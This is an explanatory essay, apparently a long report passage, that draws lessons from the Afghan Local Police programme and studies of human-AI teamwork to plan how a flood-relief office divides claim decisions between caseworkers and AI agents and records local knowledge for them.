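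SIGAR attributes the haste mainly to the withdrawal timetable, so it would be unfair to blame all this on the infantry. The infantry and the expansion also arrived together, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects. Still, without the extra soldiers the military could not have opened so many sites so quickly. Sam Wilkins, a serving Special Forces officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, therefore advises future commanders not to use infantry to enlarge such programmes. He thinks stricter quality control would have kept the number of sites to around 60, instead of the more than 170 that eventually opened. Whiteside disagrees, concluding that special forces could never have covered enough ground alone.

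They disagree partly about what the programme was for. Sixty well-run sites might have lasted longer, but they would not have filled the gap that departing troops left across the country. Adding a hundred sites with unvetted police did not fill it well either. Wilkins has the stronger argument about quality, though his smaller programme is hypothetical.

### Did the villages become safer?

A 2012 RAND study, which Wilkins summarises, found a statistically significant fall in attacks on civilians and international forces within ten months of a local police site opening. Preliminary work by Jon Bate, then a doctoral student at Stanford, also found fewer direct-fire attacks, which use weapons aimed straight at a target, such as rifles. But insurgents used more roadside and other improvised bombs, and they moved some of their attacks to neighbouring districts that had no local police.

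Bate's result makes the fall harder to interpret. If a site prevents ten attacks but seven of them happen next door instead, the programme has prevented only three, so the site looks much more successful than the programme. Displacement is also a problem for Wilkins's smaller programme, because fewer sites would leave more neighbours unprotected.

The attack records are also flawed. SIGAR notes that international forces recorded violence only where they had troops to collect and verify reports, and that insurgents often attacked places because foreigners had arrived. Some of the decline in attacks after a site opened may therefore have been an initial burst of fighting dying down.

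The programme looks less successful on measures other than attacks. Cohen (2023), in *Security, Governance and Development Beyond the Pavement*, found no correlation between the presence of local police and either survey answers about local government and security or the brightness of lights at night, a rough sign of economic activity. Fewer attacks therefore did not bring visible gains in what the programme was supposed to achieve. The police may still have had some effect, since surveys in a war zone are unreliable and night lights are a crude measure for poor villages.

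Assessments of the police units were divided. Wilkins cites a 2013 study, with extensive access to special forces leaders, which estimated that about a third of the units made their communities safer, a third were harmful and predatory, and a third were in between. USIP's *Counterinsurgency, Local Militias, and Statebuilding in Afghanistan*, a study of three provinces, found mixed and often perverse effects on local people's security. The United Nations mission was more positive in 2014, reporting that most communities with local police thought security had improved, especially where the police were recruited locally. In 2020, Clark, Gaston and colleagues wrote in *Ghosts of the Past* that the local police were about to lose their funding.

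SIGAR warns that most of the written record comes from people with a likely bias. Human rights organisations are naturally suspicious of militias, while members of the defence community have an interest in showing that the programme worked. The warning applies to much of the praise for the infantry, since Whiteside came from the infantry and Knarr and Nutsch wrote for the special operations university. Their description of what the soldiers did is probably reliable because the details are specific and the two accounts largely agree, though they draw on some of the same people. Their conclusion that the combination succeeded is less reliable. The findings on attacks cover the whole programme, so they can't show whether a split team with infantry did better or worse than a full team would have.

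### What AI could take over from such teams

Some military writers have begun to argue over how much of this village work AI could do. Scott Douglas interviewed three special operations veterans for *SOF, AI, and Changing Western Conceptions of War* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), and they pointed to two time-consuming jobs. An area study covers what a team needs to know about a place before arriving, including its economy and culture and how people there feel. A pattern-of-life analysis uses surveillance to work out a person's habits or a place's normal activity, and can take hundreds of hours. Douglas expects AI to do both faster and free people for other work.

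David Maxwell, a retired Special Forces colonel and one of the three veterans, is enthusiastic about having AI do area studies. But in National Security Journal's *Agentic Warfare, Yes*, he argues that AI agents cannot build trust with a tribal elder or establish legitimacy, and should complement special forces rather than replace them.

In *Operationally Detached* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Maurice DuClos, a retired Special Forces warrant officer, argues that technology should extend a network of people, and that such networks take years to build. He was answering Ned Marsh, a retired colonel who wants to rebuild the Green Berets around technically advanced, nearly invisible operators. DuClos's main example is northern Iraq in 2003, where 300 Green Berets and roughly 50,000 Kurdish fighters tied down thirteen Iraqi divisions. The Green Berets' unit had spent about a decade building relationships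 with the Kurds.

DuClos criticizes rotating personnel as strongly as he criticizes machines. He calls for teams to live permanently in the countries they are meant to know, because nobody becomes an expert on a country in six months. The seven-month tours in Afghanistan fit his complaint, as does the fact that infantry briefed newly arrived special forces on village politics.

All three writers argue from experience and past campaigns, and none reports a trial of AI in this work. The Afghan case is a rough check on their claims. Captain Penn had never heard of the disarmament programme that made the people of Khakrez refuse him. It was a national programme, so a competent AI compiling an area study before he left home would very probably have included it. The AI might even have predicted that disarmed villagers would be wary. But Penn needed someone willing to tell him that these particular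 villagers had suffered for giving up their weapons and blamed the foreigners for leaving.

Area studies can also contain errors that faster research doesn't fix. The programme's designers had studied Afghan society and expected villagers to be loyal to tribal elders. Experts quoted by SIGAR say that this theory was out of date and that militia commanders held the real power. An AI working from the same histories might have made the same mistake. One of the veterans Douglas interviewed also worried about enemies corrupting the data a model learns from, which could mislead a commander for a long time before anyone noticed.

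Maxwell and DuClos's position looks strongest on trust, the kind of local knowledge that depends on a relationship. An elder who nominates a recruit takes a personal risk, and he has reason to wonder whether the person asking him will still be there next year. But many of the human teams could not promise that either. AI is more likely to help by reducing the time specialists spend compiling and reading, as long as they spend the time saved with people.

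### From infantry to AI agents

An organisation can add AI agents where specialists are scarce, as the Army did with infantry. But the Army needed 46 days to prepare a battalion that already existed. An office adding agents has no such delay, so it can outgrow its vetting even faster than the village programme did.

The ratios differ too. A split team had roughly one and a half infantry soldiers for each specialist, and they patrolled together, so the specialist saw much of the work as it happened. A flood-relief caseworker has time to check only two claims in five, and she can infer little about the unchecked claims from the infantry's good record. The local police are a closer comparison, since each team was responsible for about 200 of them and many ended up working without a mentor.

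Specialists who are split across several places may lack local knowledge in the new ones. A Green Beret who moved to another valley could use the same method for raising a village guard, but he wouldn't know the elders there. Similarly, a caseworker asked to cover a second district can apply her skill with claims, but she doesn't know the district's drains, builders and families. The office could easily miss this problem because the agents keep processing claims at the usual rate, which makes the second district look staffed.

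Iron Ranger also brought its own officers, mechanics and medics, who took work off the special forces. Agents come with no such support. Somebody has to arrange their access to the property register, restart them when they stall and find out why a batch of letters went astray. In an office of four, a caseworker will do this work unless the office assigns somebody else, and will lose some of the time the agents were supposed to save.

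The biggest difference between infantrymen and agents is in what they remember afterwards. An infantryman who spent a year in a village remembered who was feuding with whom, even if nobody had told him to write it down. An agent does not normally carry what it learns during one claim into the next. For example, a caseworker might tell an agent to telephone the tenants of a certain block of flats because letters sent there go missing. Unless she or the agent records this where later runs will read it, another agent will write to the same block tomorrow. Once it is recorded, every agent in the office can use it within minutes, including those working for a new caseworker who has never seen the building. That is faster than any battalion could spread a soldier's knowledge. But if the post starts arriving again and nobody changes the note, the agents will all keep telephoning.

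## Dividing the work between specialists and agents

A flood claim involves several decisions, and only some of them need a caseworker. An agent can compare an address with a flood map as well as she can, but it may not know about a bad drain. If the office assigns decisions rather than whole claims, it can spend the caseworkers' 32 hours a day on the decisions that their knowledge can change.

### Rating each decision

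The office first lists the decisions in an ordinary claim. For each one, it asks how much local knowledge is needed, how much harm an error would do, whether the office could undo it, and how easily somebody could check the result. It can then assign the decision as follows.

1. If the decision depends on local knowledge that the office can't pass on to the agents, a specialist makes it.
2. If it doesn't, and errors are cheap and reversible, the agents make it alone.
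3. If errors are costly or permanent, the agents propose an answer and a specialist approves it. This works only if she can check a proposal in much less time than she would need to decide from scratch. Otherwise she should make the decision herself, because she would end up approving proposals she hadn't really checked.

| Decision | Local knowledge | Harm from an error | Checking | Who decides |
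|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the claim complete? | None | Small; the office can ask again | Easy | Agents alone |
| Was the building in the flooded area? | Little | Moderate; the office can correct it | Easy, from the map | Agents alone |
| Should the office pay more than its normal limit? | Some, such as which builders overcharge, but easy to write down | Large; the family may have spent the money | Fairly easy, from prices and receipts | Agents propose, caseworker approves |
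| Did the flood cause the damage, if the records and photographs disagree? | Often a lot | Large | Hard | Caseworker |
| Should the office refuse the claim? | Often a lot | Large; the family may not appeal | Hard | Caseworker |

Teams can easily underestimate the harm. A refusal can seem reversible because the family can appeal, but some families don't know they have that right. Copies of an agent also tend to share their mistakes, so misreading one insurer's date format, which does little harm in a single claim, can do a good deal over a week of 400 claims a day.

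*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly recommends concentrating human attention just before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, where uncertainty is high, and where an action affects people other than whoever delegated the work. That last condition is too broad for a relief office, since every claim affects a family outside it. The paper is more useful on the time an office saves. It argues that checking moves rather than disappears, because somebody still has to set the limits of the agents' authority, make sure there is enough of a record to investigate, and repair mistakes.

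*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a simpler division, the "AI sandwich", in which people define what they want, agents do the work, and people verify the output. But a caseworker may be most useful halfway through a claim, for example by telling the agent to look at the photographs of the house next door.

### Automating part of a decision

Agents can also do part of the work behind a caseworker's decision. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and carrying out the choice. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. An older scale rated each system as a whole at one of ten levels, so it poorly described a system that gathers all the information automatically but leaves every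 decision to people.

When a caseworker has to decide whether the flood caused the damage, agents could collect the photographs, river levels and neighbours' claims without any help, and compare the water marks. The caseworker would then decide, and the agents would send the letter and the payment order without asking her again.

Parasuraman and colleagues judge a design first by its effects on the people who work with it: their mental workload, their grasp of the situation, whether they become complacent and whether they lose skills. The secondary criteria are reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. The two sets of criteria are connected. In an office that decides whether families get money, for example, an overloaded or complacent caseworker will miss the agents' errors.

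Automating the first two stages carries risk even when a caseworker makes the decision, because her decision depends on what the agents bring her. If they never fetch the photograph of the house next door, she won't see that its tide mark is higher, and she may decide confidently on incomplete evidence. Caseworkers should therefore help choose what the agents gather, and each should be able to open the original files.

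### Passing up the exceptions

Decisions that usually need no local knowledge will sometimes need it. In *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, the economist Garicano (2000) explained why organisations so often have one group for routine problems and another for exceptions. Ideally, each problem would go straight to somebody who can solve it, but finding that person can be difficult. Garicano showed that a natural solution is then a hierarchy in which workers learn to solve the common or easy problems and pass the rest to specialised problem solvers.

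The expert's time limits how many workers she can support. Let one unit of time be what a worker needs for one problem. Workers solve a share F of their problems and pass up the remaining 1 − F, and each exception takes the expert h units of time. In one unit of time, n workers therefore pass up n(1 − F) problems, which cost the expert n × h × (1 − F) units. She has only one unit to spend, so n × h × (1 − F) = 1, and

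n = 1 / (h(1 − F)).

Suppose an agent spends 30 minutes on each claim and passes 12% of claims up to a caseworker, who spends 12 minutes on each. Then h = 12/30 = 0.4, and n = 1 / (0.4 × 0.12) = 20.8, so one caseworker could support about 21 agents. In an eight-hour day the agents would work through about 333 claims and pass up 40, which would take the caseworker the full eight hours. That would leave no time for audits, which are checks of randomly chosen claims that the agents finished without passing them up.

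This is still a good use of her day. By taking only exceptions, she completes 40 claims that the agents could not. She would complete 16 if she processed claims from start to finish at the agents' pace.

An office should measure a caseworker's capacity in claims rather than agents. If the agents became three times as fast, h would rise to 1.2 and the formula would give seven agents, but those seven would get through about as many claims as before. If the share of claims passed up to the caseworker fell to 6%, the caseworker could support twice as many claims, and if it rose to 24%, half as many.

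The formula assumes that workers notice when they can't solve a problem, but an agent that mistakes drain damage for flood damage doesn't notice its error. If 5% of the 293 claims that the agents settle alone were wrong, about 15 wrong decisions a day would go out without the caseworker seeing them. The formula also leaves out waiting and switching between cases, which further lower the number of agents a caseworker can supervise. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), the number of agents an expert can oversee also depends on the goal, the field and how an organisation weighs cost against reliability. An office that hands out small emergency grants could accept more agents per caseworker than one that decides whether houses are safe to live in.

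The standard version of this theory assumes that experts know everything their workers know and more, but an agent may well know the compensation rules better than the caseworker supervising it. *The Turing Valley* (2024) extends the theory to two kinds of knowledge, with the AI ahead in one and the person ahead in the other. Hierarchies then have an extra benefit, because the two can combine their knowledge to solve problems that neither could solve alone. It follows that agents should pass claims up to the caseworker when local knowledge matters, which isn't always when the agents find them hard, since a tangled question about who owns a house may be even harder for the caseworker.

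### AI as worker, expert or adviser

Ide and Talamàs (2023) added AI to Garicano's theory in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* and worked out who would do what across an economy. In their model, people differ in knowledge, while all AI agents know the same amount and can do anything that a person with the same knowledge can do. Computing power is plentiful, so people's time is the scarce resource.

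The results depend on how much the AI knows. If it knows about as much as the people who previously did routine work, firms use it as a worker. The most knowledgeable people switch to helping AI workers, and some former workers become problem solvers. The people who remain workers produce less because the problem solvers who help them know less than the ones who helped them before.

If the AI knows about as much as the people who used to solve problems, firms use it as an expert to help the least knowledgeable workers, and some human experts go back to routine work. In both cases the most knowledgeable people earn more, as long as helping takes little enough time and the AI can't solve every problem.

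With the stronger AI, everyone who remains an expert supervises more workers than before. But with the weaker AI, the top experts supervise fewer, because AI workers refer more problems to them than their very good human workers did. Similarly, replacing a capable assistant with a less capable agent could take up more of a caseworker's time, no matter how cheap the agent is.

Ide and Talamàs also consider AI that can only give advice, for technical or legal reasons. This helps the least knowledgeable people most, because they can get answers cheaply and the AI doesn't compete with them for routine work. Total output is lower than when the AI can also work alone, because some computing power goes unused. A relief office could do this by hiring temporary staff to process claims and giving them an AI that answers questions about the rules. But the temporary staff would lack local knowledge too,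 so the office's main shortage would remain.

These predictions come from a model that assumes everyone can see exactly how much everyone else knows, and that a failed attempt produces nothing and does no damage. The supporting evidence is thin. In investment banking, for example, junior analysts have become more distant from senior partners as AI has taken over tasks that used to involve them. This fits the model's case of AI as a worker but does not test the theory.

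### Do people and AI do better together?

In experiments with AI, people often fail to improve on the AI's work, although the theory of hierarchies relies on an expert being able to improve on what the workers give her. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did worse by 0.23 than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI.

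The average combines two opposite effects. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. One group of researchers used an AI that was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to ignore the AI.

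Results also varied with the kind of task. Choosing between fixed options, as a caseworker does when deciding whether to pay a claim, was associated with a loss of 0.27. Open-ended work such as writing was associated with a gain of 0.19, though the gain could have been due to chance.

Most of these experiments tested advice rather than a division of labour. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Only three experiments fixed in advance which subtasks each side would do, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The comparison is also strict, because choosing the better performer from the same results used in the comparison slightly overstates its performance. A person may also be worth including, despite some loss of average accuracy, if they prevent rare but very serious errors.

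In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the earlier analysis with studies of generative AI and found that the loss persisted. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured AI alone, the combination fell short of the better performer by 0.35. Earlier experiments had given some reason to think the loss might disappear with newer AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that those from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect in either direction.

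This time, combinations did better where people and AI divided the labour, for instance by handling different subtasks. The 2024 analysis had found no such significant effect. The new finding is only weak support for splitting the work into decisions. Experiments that divided the labour may have differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues examined so many features that one result at this level of significance (p = 0.031) could easily be due to chance. AI agents also found the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step.

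Another obstacle is deciding which cases to give to people. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, put questions about facts, long documents and deception to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and to more than 420 people recruited online. The model answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, and a majority vote of the people answered 49.9% correctly. Routing questions between them by confidence raised accuracy only to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence did little to identify those questions because it was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

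Xu and colleagues also tried breaking up the questions on which the model was least confident and giving people the parts where its confidence was low. This raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, where the parts were fairly independent. It didn't improve their accuracy at detecting deception, presumably because the questions were split by conversation topic rather than by signs of lying. A relief office that splits claims into separate decisions could likewise miss a claim that is suspicious as a whole even though each document looks fine, so somebody should occasionally read a claim from beginning to end.

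The online participants had no special knowledge of the material, so caseworkers could well beat that 8.9%. They may also need to learn where the agents go wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most neglected features that help people learn, such as telling participants how their decisions turned out. It found tentative evidence of better results in the studies that gave such feedback. AI explanations were associated with better combined performance when people also received feedback, and with worse performance when they did not.

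Doctors have expertise that online participants lack, but their results from working with AI are mixed. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with AI help and 65% without. That is a useful gain over unaided doctors, but it doesn't establish whether doctors with AI help did better than the AI alone.

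*Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a trial in which AI help did not improve the average performance of 227 radiologists, apparently because they gave its output too little weight. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, whose team ran the trial, proposes dividing the work by case, with the AI reading the scans it is confident about and doctors reading the others. This would work well only if the AI's confidence were more reliable than it was for Xu and colleagues.

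### An AI that interviews patients for a physician

Google researchers tried dividing the work by stage instead. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) had an AI system called AMIE interview patients by text and a physician make the decision.

1. AMIE asks about symptoms and medical history, forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks further questions to narrow it down. It must not give the patient a diagnosis or any other personal medical advice. A second agent screens every reply for such advice before the patient sees it.
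2. Another agent writes a structured note with the symptoms, findings, likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
3. At a convenient time, a physician reads the note next to the full transcript and edits what she thinks is wrong. She then approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

For comparison, 20 early-career doctors, ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants did AMIE's job under the same ban on giving advice. Actors played 60 invented patients, once for AMIE and once for each comparison group. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them, and 19 others rated the results.

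| | AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without personal medical advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Important warning signs covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Physician approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |
| Physician's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 20% | 16.7% |

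AMIE did most of its share of the work better than the people did. The reviewing physicians' edits improved its diagnoses in four of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. This may partly be regression towards the mean, since a good diagnosis leaves less room for improvement than a poor one. Even so, it resembles the pattern in the meta-analyses, where a person with the final say tended to make a stronger AI's work worse.

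The physicians helped more by improving the follow-up plans and consistently correcting details that AMIE had got wrong or made up. Some of these errors were potentially serious. In one case, AMIE missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore considered an inflamed gallbladder less likely. A reviewer in such a system might do best to check the facts against the transcript, plan the follow-up, and change a diagnosis only when she can give a specific reason.

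Reviewing a case took a physician about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study, so one physician could handle about 1.7 times as many patients. The gain is modest compared with 21 agents per caseworker because the physician reviews every case, so 1 − F in Garicano's formula equals 1. In the flood-relief calculation, most of the saving comes from claims that no caseworker looks at.

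All the researchers worked for Alphabet, Google's parent company, except one at Harvard Medical School. They warn that the study doesn't reproduce how any real clinic works. Actors played the patients, and the consultations were by text, whereas doctors normally have other ways to examine and talk to patients. The comparison groups had no training in taking a history without giving advice, which is especially unnatural for doctors, so the study probably underestimates how well they can do the job. The reviewing physicians had no special training for their task either, and independent raters thought they had failed to edit the message to the patient appropriately in 43% of AMIE's cases. In interviews, the reviewers complained that they had too few ways to contact the patient directly.

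The reviewers also did not know the patients. A family doctor may remember that a man never admits to pain, or that his wife, who usually looks after him, has just gone into hospital. The study could therefore test what general medical skill adds to an AI, but not what local knowledge adds. A relief office that copied the arrangement would need to send each claim to the caseworker who knows the area, and let her call the family before deciding.

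## Turning local knowledge into instructions for agents

An office has to give its agents the local knowledge they need for the decisions it leaves to them. Suppose a flood-relief caseworker knows that 14 and 16 River Road are one household, even though they have separate front doors and separate entries in the property register. The office can store this fact for its agents in several ways, which differ in how reliably agents use it, how it goes out of date and whether anyone can withdraw it.

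### Six ways to store it

*Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes material given to a model while it works from changes to the model itself. An office changes the model by fine-tuning, which means training it further on the office's own examples. It can also leave the model unchanged and enforce a hard rule, which is ordinary software that blocks an action regardless of the model's output.

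| Method | Carries well | Loses | How it goes stale | Who should change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions that every agent reads | General rules and unusual procedures | Exceptions, and anything the writer found too obvious to mention | Old rules pile up because nobody deletes them | One named editor |
| Worked cases, with the decision and the reasons | Judgement that is hard to put into a rule | The limits of the example; an agent may copy an irrelevant detail | The policy changes but the old decisions stay | Caseworkers choose them, the editor removes them |
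| Searchable records that agents look up | Facts about particular addresses, builders and families | Anything the agent doesn't look up | One entry at a time, with no visible sign | The caseworker for the district |
| Lasting memory, notes that agents write and reuse | Small practical lessons that no person would write up | The circumstances behind a lesson | Quickly, as agents build new guesses on old ones | Agents propose, a caseworker confirms |
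| Fine-tuning | Patterns across thousands of cases, including tacit skill | Single facts, and who supplied them | All at once, when conditions change | Technical staff, with the caseworkers' consent |
| Hard rules in software | Limits that must always hold, such as a payment ceiling | All discretion | They apply exactly as written until someone rewrites them | A manager and a programmer together |

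Some of these methods are much easier to undo than others. An editor can strike a family's name from a written instruction and keep the rest. Ekelhart and colleagues point out that an office can filter a searchable store only if it recorded who supplied each item, for what purpose and under what promise of confidentiality. After fine-tuning, there is no separate item to delete because the contribution is spread across the model's weights. Methods for making a model "unlearn" something are hard to verify and can damage its other abilities. Facts about families change often and may have to be withdrawn, so fine-tuning is a poor way to store them.

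### One fact, written out

The caseworker's first version of the River Road fact might be "14 and 16 are the same family". An agent could take this to mean that a repair claim for the second building is a duplicate, and refuse it. Asking her what would change her answer, as in the interviews described earlier, might produce this instead:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Rule | Treat 14 and 16 River Road as one household for the emergency living grant. Assess damage to the two buildings separately. |
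| Reason | The office pays this grant once per household, and the two houses share a kitchen and living expenses. |
| Source | District caseworker, home visit on 2 November 2026. The family agreed to this note. |
| Expiry | 2 May 2027, or earlier if anyone moves in or out. |
| If in doubt | If a claim names someone new, or a document suggests separate households, do not pay or refuse the grant. Ask the district caseworker. |

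The reason helps agents handle situations the rule doesn't mention. If the office later introduces a grant for each building, an agent can work out that the household rule doesn't apply to that grant. A later reader can see from the source whom to ask and how good the evidence was. The expiry date forces somebody to check. Six months is a guess, but a note about a family should probably expire sooner than one about a drain. Once the note expires, the agents should ask the caseworker rather than go back to treating the houses as two households.

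Few claims concern River Road, so the note belongs in a searchable record under both addresses rather than in the standing instructions, where thousands of such notes would bury the general rules. But an agent may not look up the address, so the office could also link the two addresses in its payment software and have the software hold any second living grant for a caseworker. The software should not refuse the grant outright, because the family may have since split up, which the software can't detect.

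### Passing on the practice of the best workers

The best-known evidence that AI can pass on expert practice comes from a system that advised people. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer-support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for an American software company. An AI firm had fine-tuned a language model on past chats, each labeled with its outcome and whether the company considered the worker a top performer. The assistant suggested replies, which workers could edit or ignore.

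Training places were limited, so workers on the same team got access at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The researchers could therefore compare how a worker's results changed after she got access with how results changed among colleagues who did not yet have it. Access raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15%, from an average of two to about 2.3. The least skilled fifth of workers improved by 36%. The most skilled fifth solved no more problems per hour, and they solved a slightly smaller share of problems and had slightly less satisfied customers.

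Two further findings suggest that the assistant was spreading good practice. Less skilled workers began to write more like highly skilled ones, and workers who had used the assistant kept some of their gains when it was out of order. But the assistant also linked to technical documents and improved workers' English, which may also have contributed to the gains. There was no comparison assistant that had not learned from the top performers, so the share of the gains that came from their example is unknown. Managers also chose who got access first, although a small randomised pilot produced similar results.

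In a later experiment, reported in *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a random selection of Alibaba's customer-service workers an AI assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution. Chats became shorter and ratings rose, but customers came back with the same problem within three days about as often as before. Weaker workers again gained most, while the top fifth gave worse service. A relief office that tried something similar should count reopened claims as well as speed.

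Both companies could learn from huge numbers of recorded chats that showed the experts' skill. This is good evidence that AI can pass on a way of working, but little evidence that it can pass on an office's knowledge of facts such as the drain, which no transcript contains.

### When instruction files help

Studies of written instructions for agents have reached conflicting results. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents files of expert procedures for 87 tasks in fields from finance to natural science. Across 18 combinations of model and software, the files raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Short, focused sets of files worked better than exhaustive ones. The gain was 29 percentage points in natural science but only 12 in software engineering, where models had probably learned more of the procedures in training. Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks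 on which the files made no measurable difference, so an ordinary office should expect a smaller gain.

Agents that wrote their own files before starting scored 8 to 12 points lower than agents with no files, partly because some of the files presented wrong information as certain. That result may not last. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a method that refines such files automatically and reached 60.7% on 83 tasks from the same benchmark, compared with 56.4% for files written by people. The human files still scored higher in finance, cybersecurity and science. Refinement also needs some way to score each attempt, and it cannot supply local facts such as who lives at 16 River Road.

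Two studies of programming found little or no benefit from such instructions. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested the instruction files that many software projects now keep for agents. On 138 tasks, files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance, while files written by AI lowered it by about two points. Both kinds increased costs by around a fifth because the agents ran more tests and read more files. The agents did follow the instructions. They used one tool an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise.

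*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared agents that always saw the instructions, agents that could look them up and agents that had none. Success rates differed by no more than six points across 288 runs, although with only 17 tasks the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect. In attempts that nearly succeeded, the agents had usually lacked skill rather than a fact about the project. One warning did seem to help. In a project whose instructions said that the full test suite took over 20 minutes, one agent ran the suite less often and finished about 24% sooner, though on only five tasks.

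These results are compatible. A programming agent can discover most facts about a project by reading its code, so a file that describes the code adds cost but little benefit, whereas the benchmark files supplied procedures that the models didn't already know. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore advise people to write down only what agents can't find elsewhere. The River Road note meets that standard, but a description of how the property register works probably doesn't if agents can read the register's own guide. An office can check whether a new instruction helps by running the same old claims with and without it.

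### Lessons that agents store themselves

Agents can also build their own memory, and the main choice is whether to keep whole cases or only the lessons from them. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, compared the two on simulated household, shopping and science tasks with three models. Agents that kept full records of earlier attempts succeeded 53.5% of the time on average, compared with 49.0% for agents that kept only the rules they had inferred. The best design succeeded 59.9% of the time. It kept the full records, usually drew fresh guidance from them for each task and then discarded the guidance. A rule inferred from one case may depend on conditions absent from the next, and an agent can detect this from the full record.

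Another solution is to store the lesson with a link to the case it came from. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) reports that this lowered a measure of how often memory made agents fail tasks they could otherwise solve, from 6.5% to 4.5%. The source line in the River Road note works the same way, since it leads back to a visit somebody can check.

Memory also gets less reliable as facts change. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) found that 11 of 14 models and memory systems did worse when the history they had to track grew from a week to three months. One fell from 69 to 46 out of about 100 on a score that accounts for outdated facts. An expiry date therefore matters for a relief office, whose claimants keep moving between relatives and temporary housing.

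### Directives that helped and directives that did harm

Even a correct instruction can make agents perform worse. Tran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Authority Injection*, were trying to fix two weaknesses of corrections typed as ordinary text. A model has to guess what the correction covers and how long it lasts, and the correction loses influence as later messages pile up. In their system, a supervisor fills in a form for one of three kinds of directive:

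- A constraint states a limit that the model can't see, such as a robot's failing battery. It normally lasts until the supervisor lifts it or the job ends.
- A priority makes a job more urgent and expires when the job is done.
- A strategy tells the robots how to coordinate, for example by staying in separate areas. It can expire after a set number of planning rounds.

Software rejects incomplete forms and prevents the model from writing or deleting directives. It puts the current directives at the top of everything the model reads, with constraints first, then priorities, then strategies. The model could still disobey, so even what Tran and colleagues call a "hard" constraint is an instruction rather than a rule that software enforces by blocking the action.

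The tests used nine language models, many of them now old, to direct simulated robots in eight scenarios. In one, an urgent job lay in a sealed room that no robot could reach. Four models scored zero without a directive and between 50% and 75% with one. But when an urgent search job appeared partway through another scenario, the directive cut one model's success rate from 80% to zero and another's from 80% to 17%. GPT-4o fell from 100% to 57% when the robots had to take turns in a narrow corridor.

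Across the 71 published comparisons, success rose in 18, fell in 13 and stayed the same in 40. In one further case, a model reasoned at such length about the directive and the jobs that it reached its output limit before assigning any. Larger models did not reliably perform better.

With five runs per condition, some of these changes may be due to chance. The comparison models received no directive, so the experiment can't show whether a form works better than a plain sentence with the same information. The harm is still a good reason to test a new instruction both on the claims it should fix and on claims the agents already handle well.

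### One wrong rule, copied to every agent

A mistake in an instruction reaches every agent that reads it. Suppose agents process 400 claims a day, with an independent 1% chance of a mistake on each. They would average four mistakes a day and make more than ten on fewer than one day in 300. Now suppose that all 400 claims depend on one instruction that has a 1% chance of being wrong. The expected number of mistakes is still four, but the agents will get either every claim right or every claim wrong. Asking a second agent to check won't help if it has read the same instruction.

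If the caseworker means 14 and 16 River Road but types "14 to 60" by mistake, she tells the agents to treat the 24 houses on that side of the road as one household. Agents that follow instructions as faithfully as those in Gloaguen and colleagues' study would pay one living grant and withhold the other 23. The line about doubtful cases offers some protection, because the other claims would name people the note doesn't mention.

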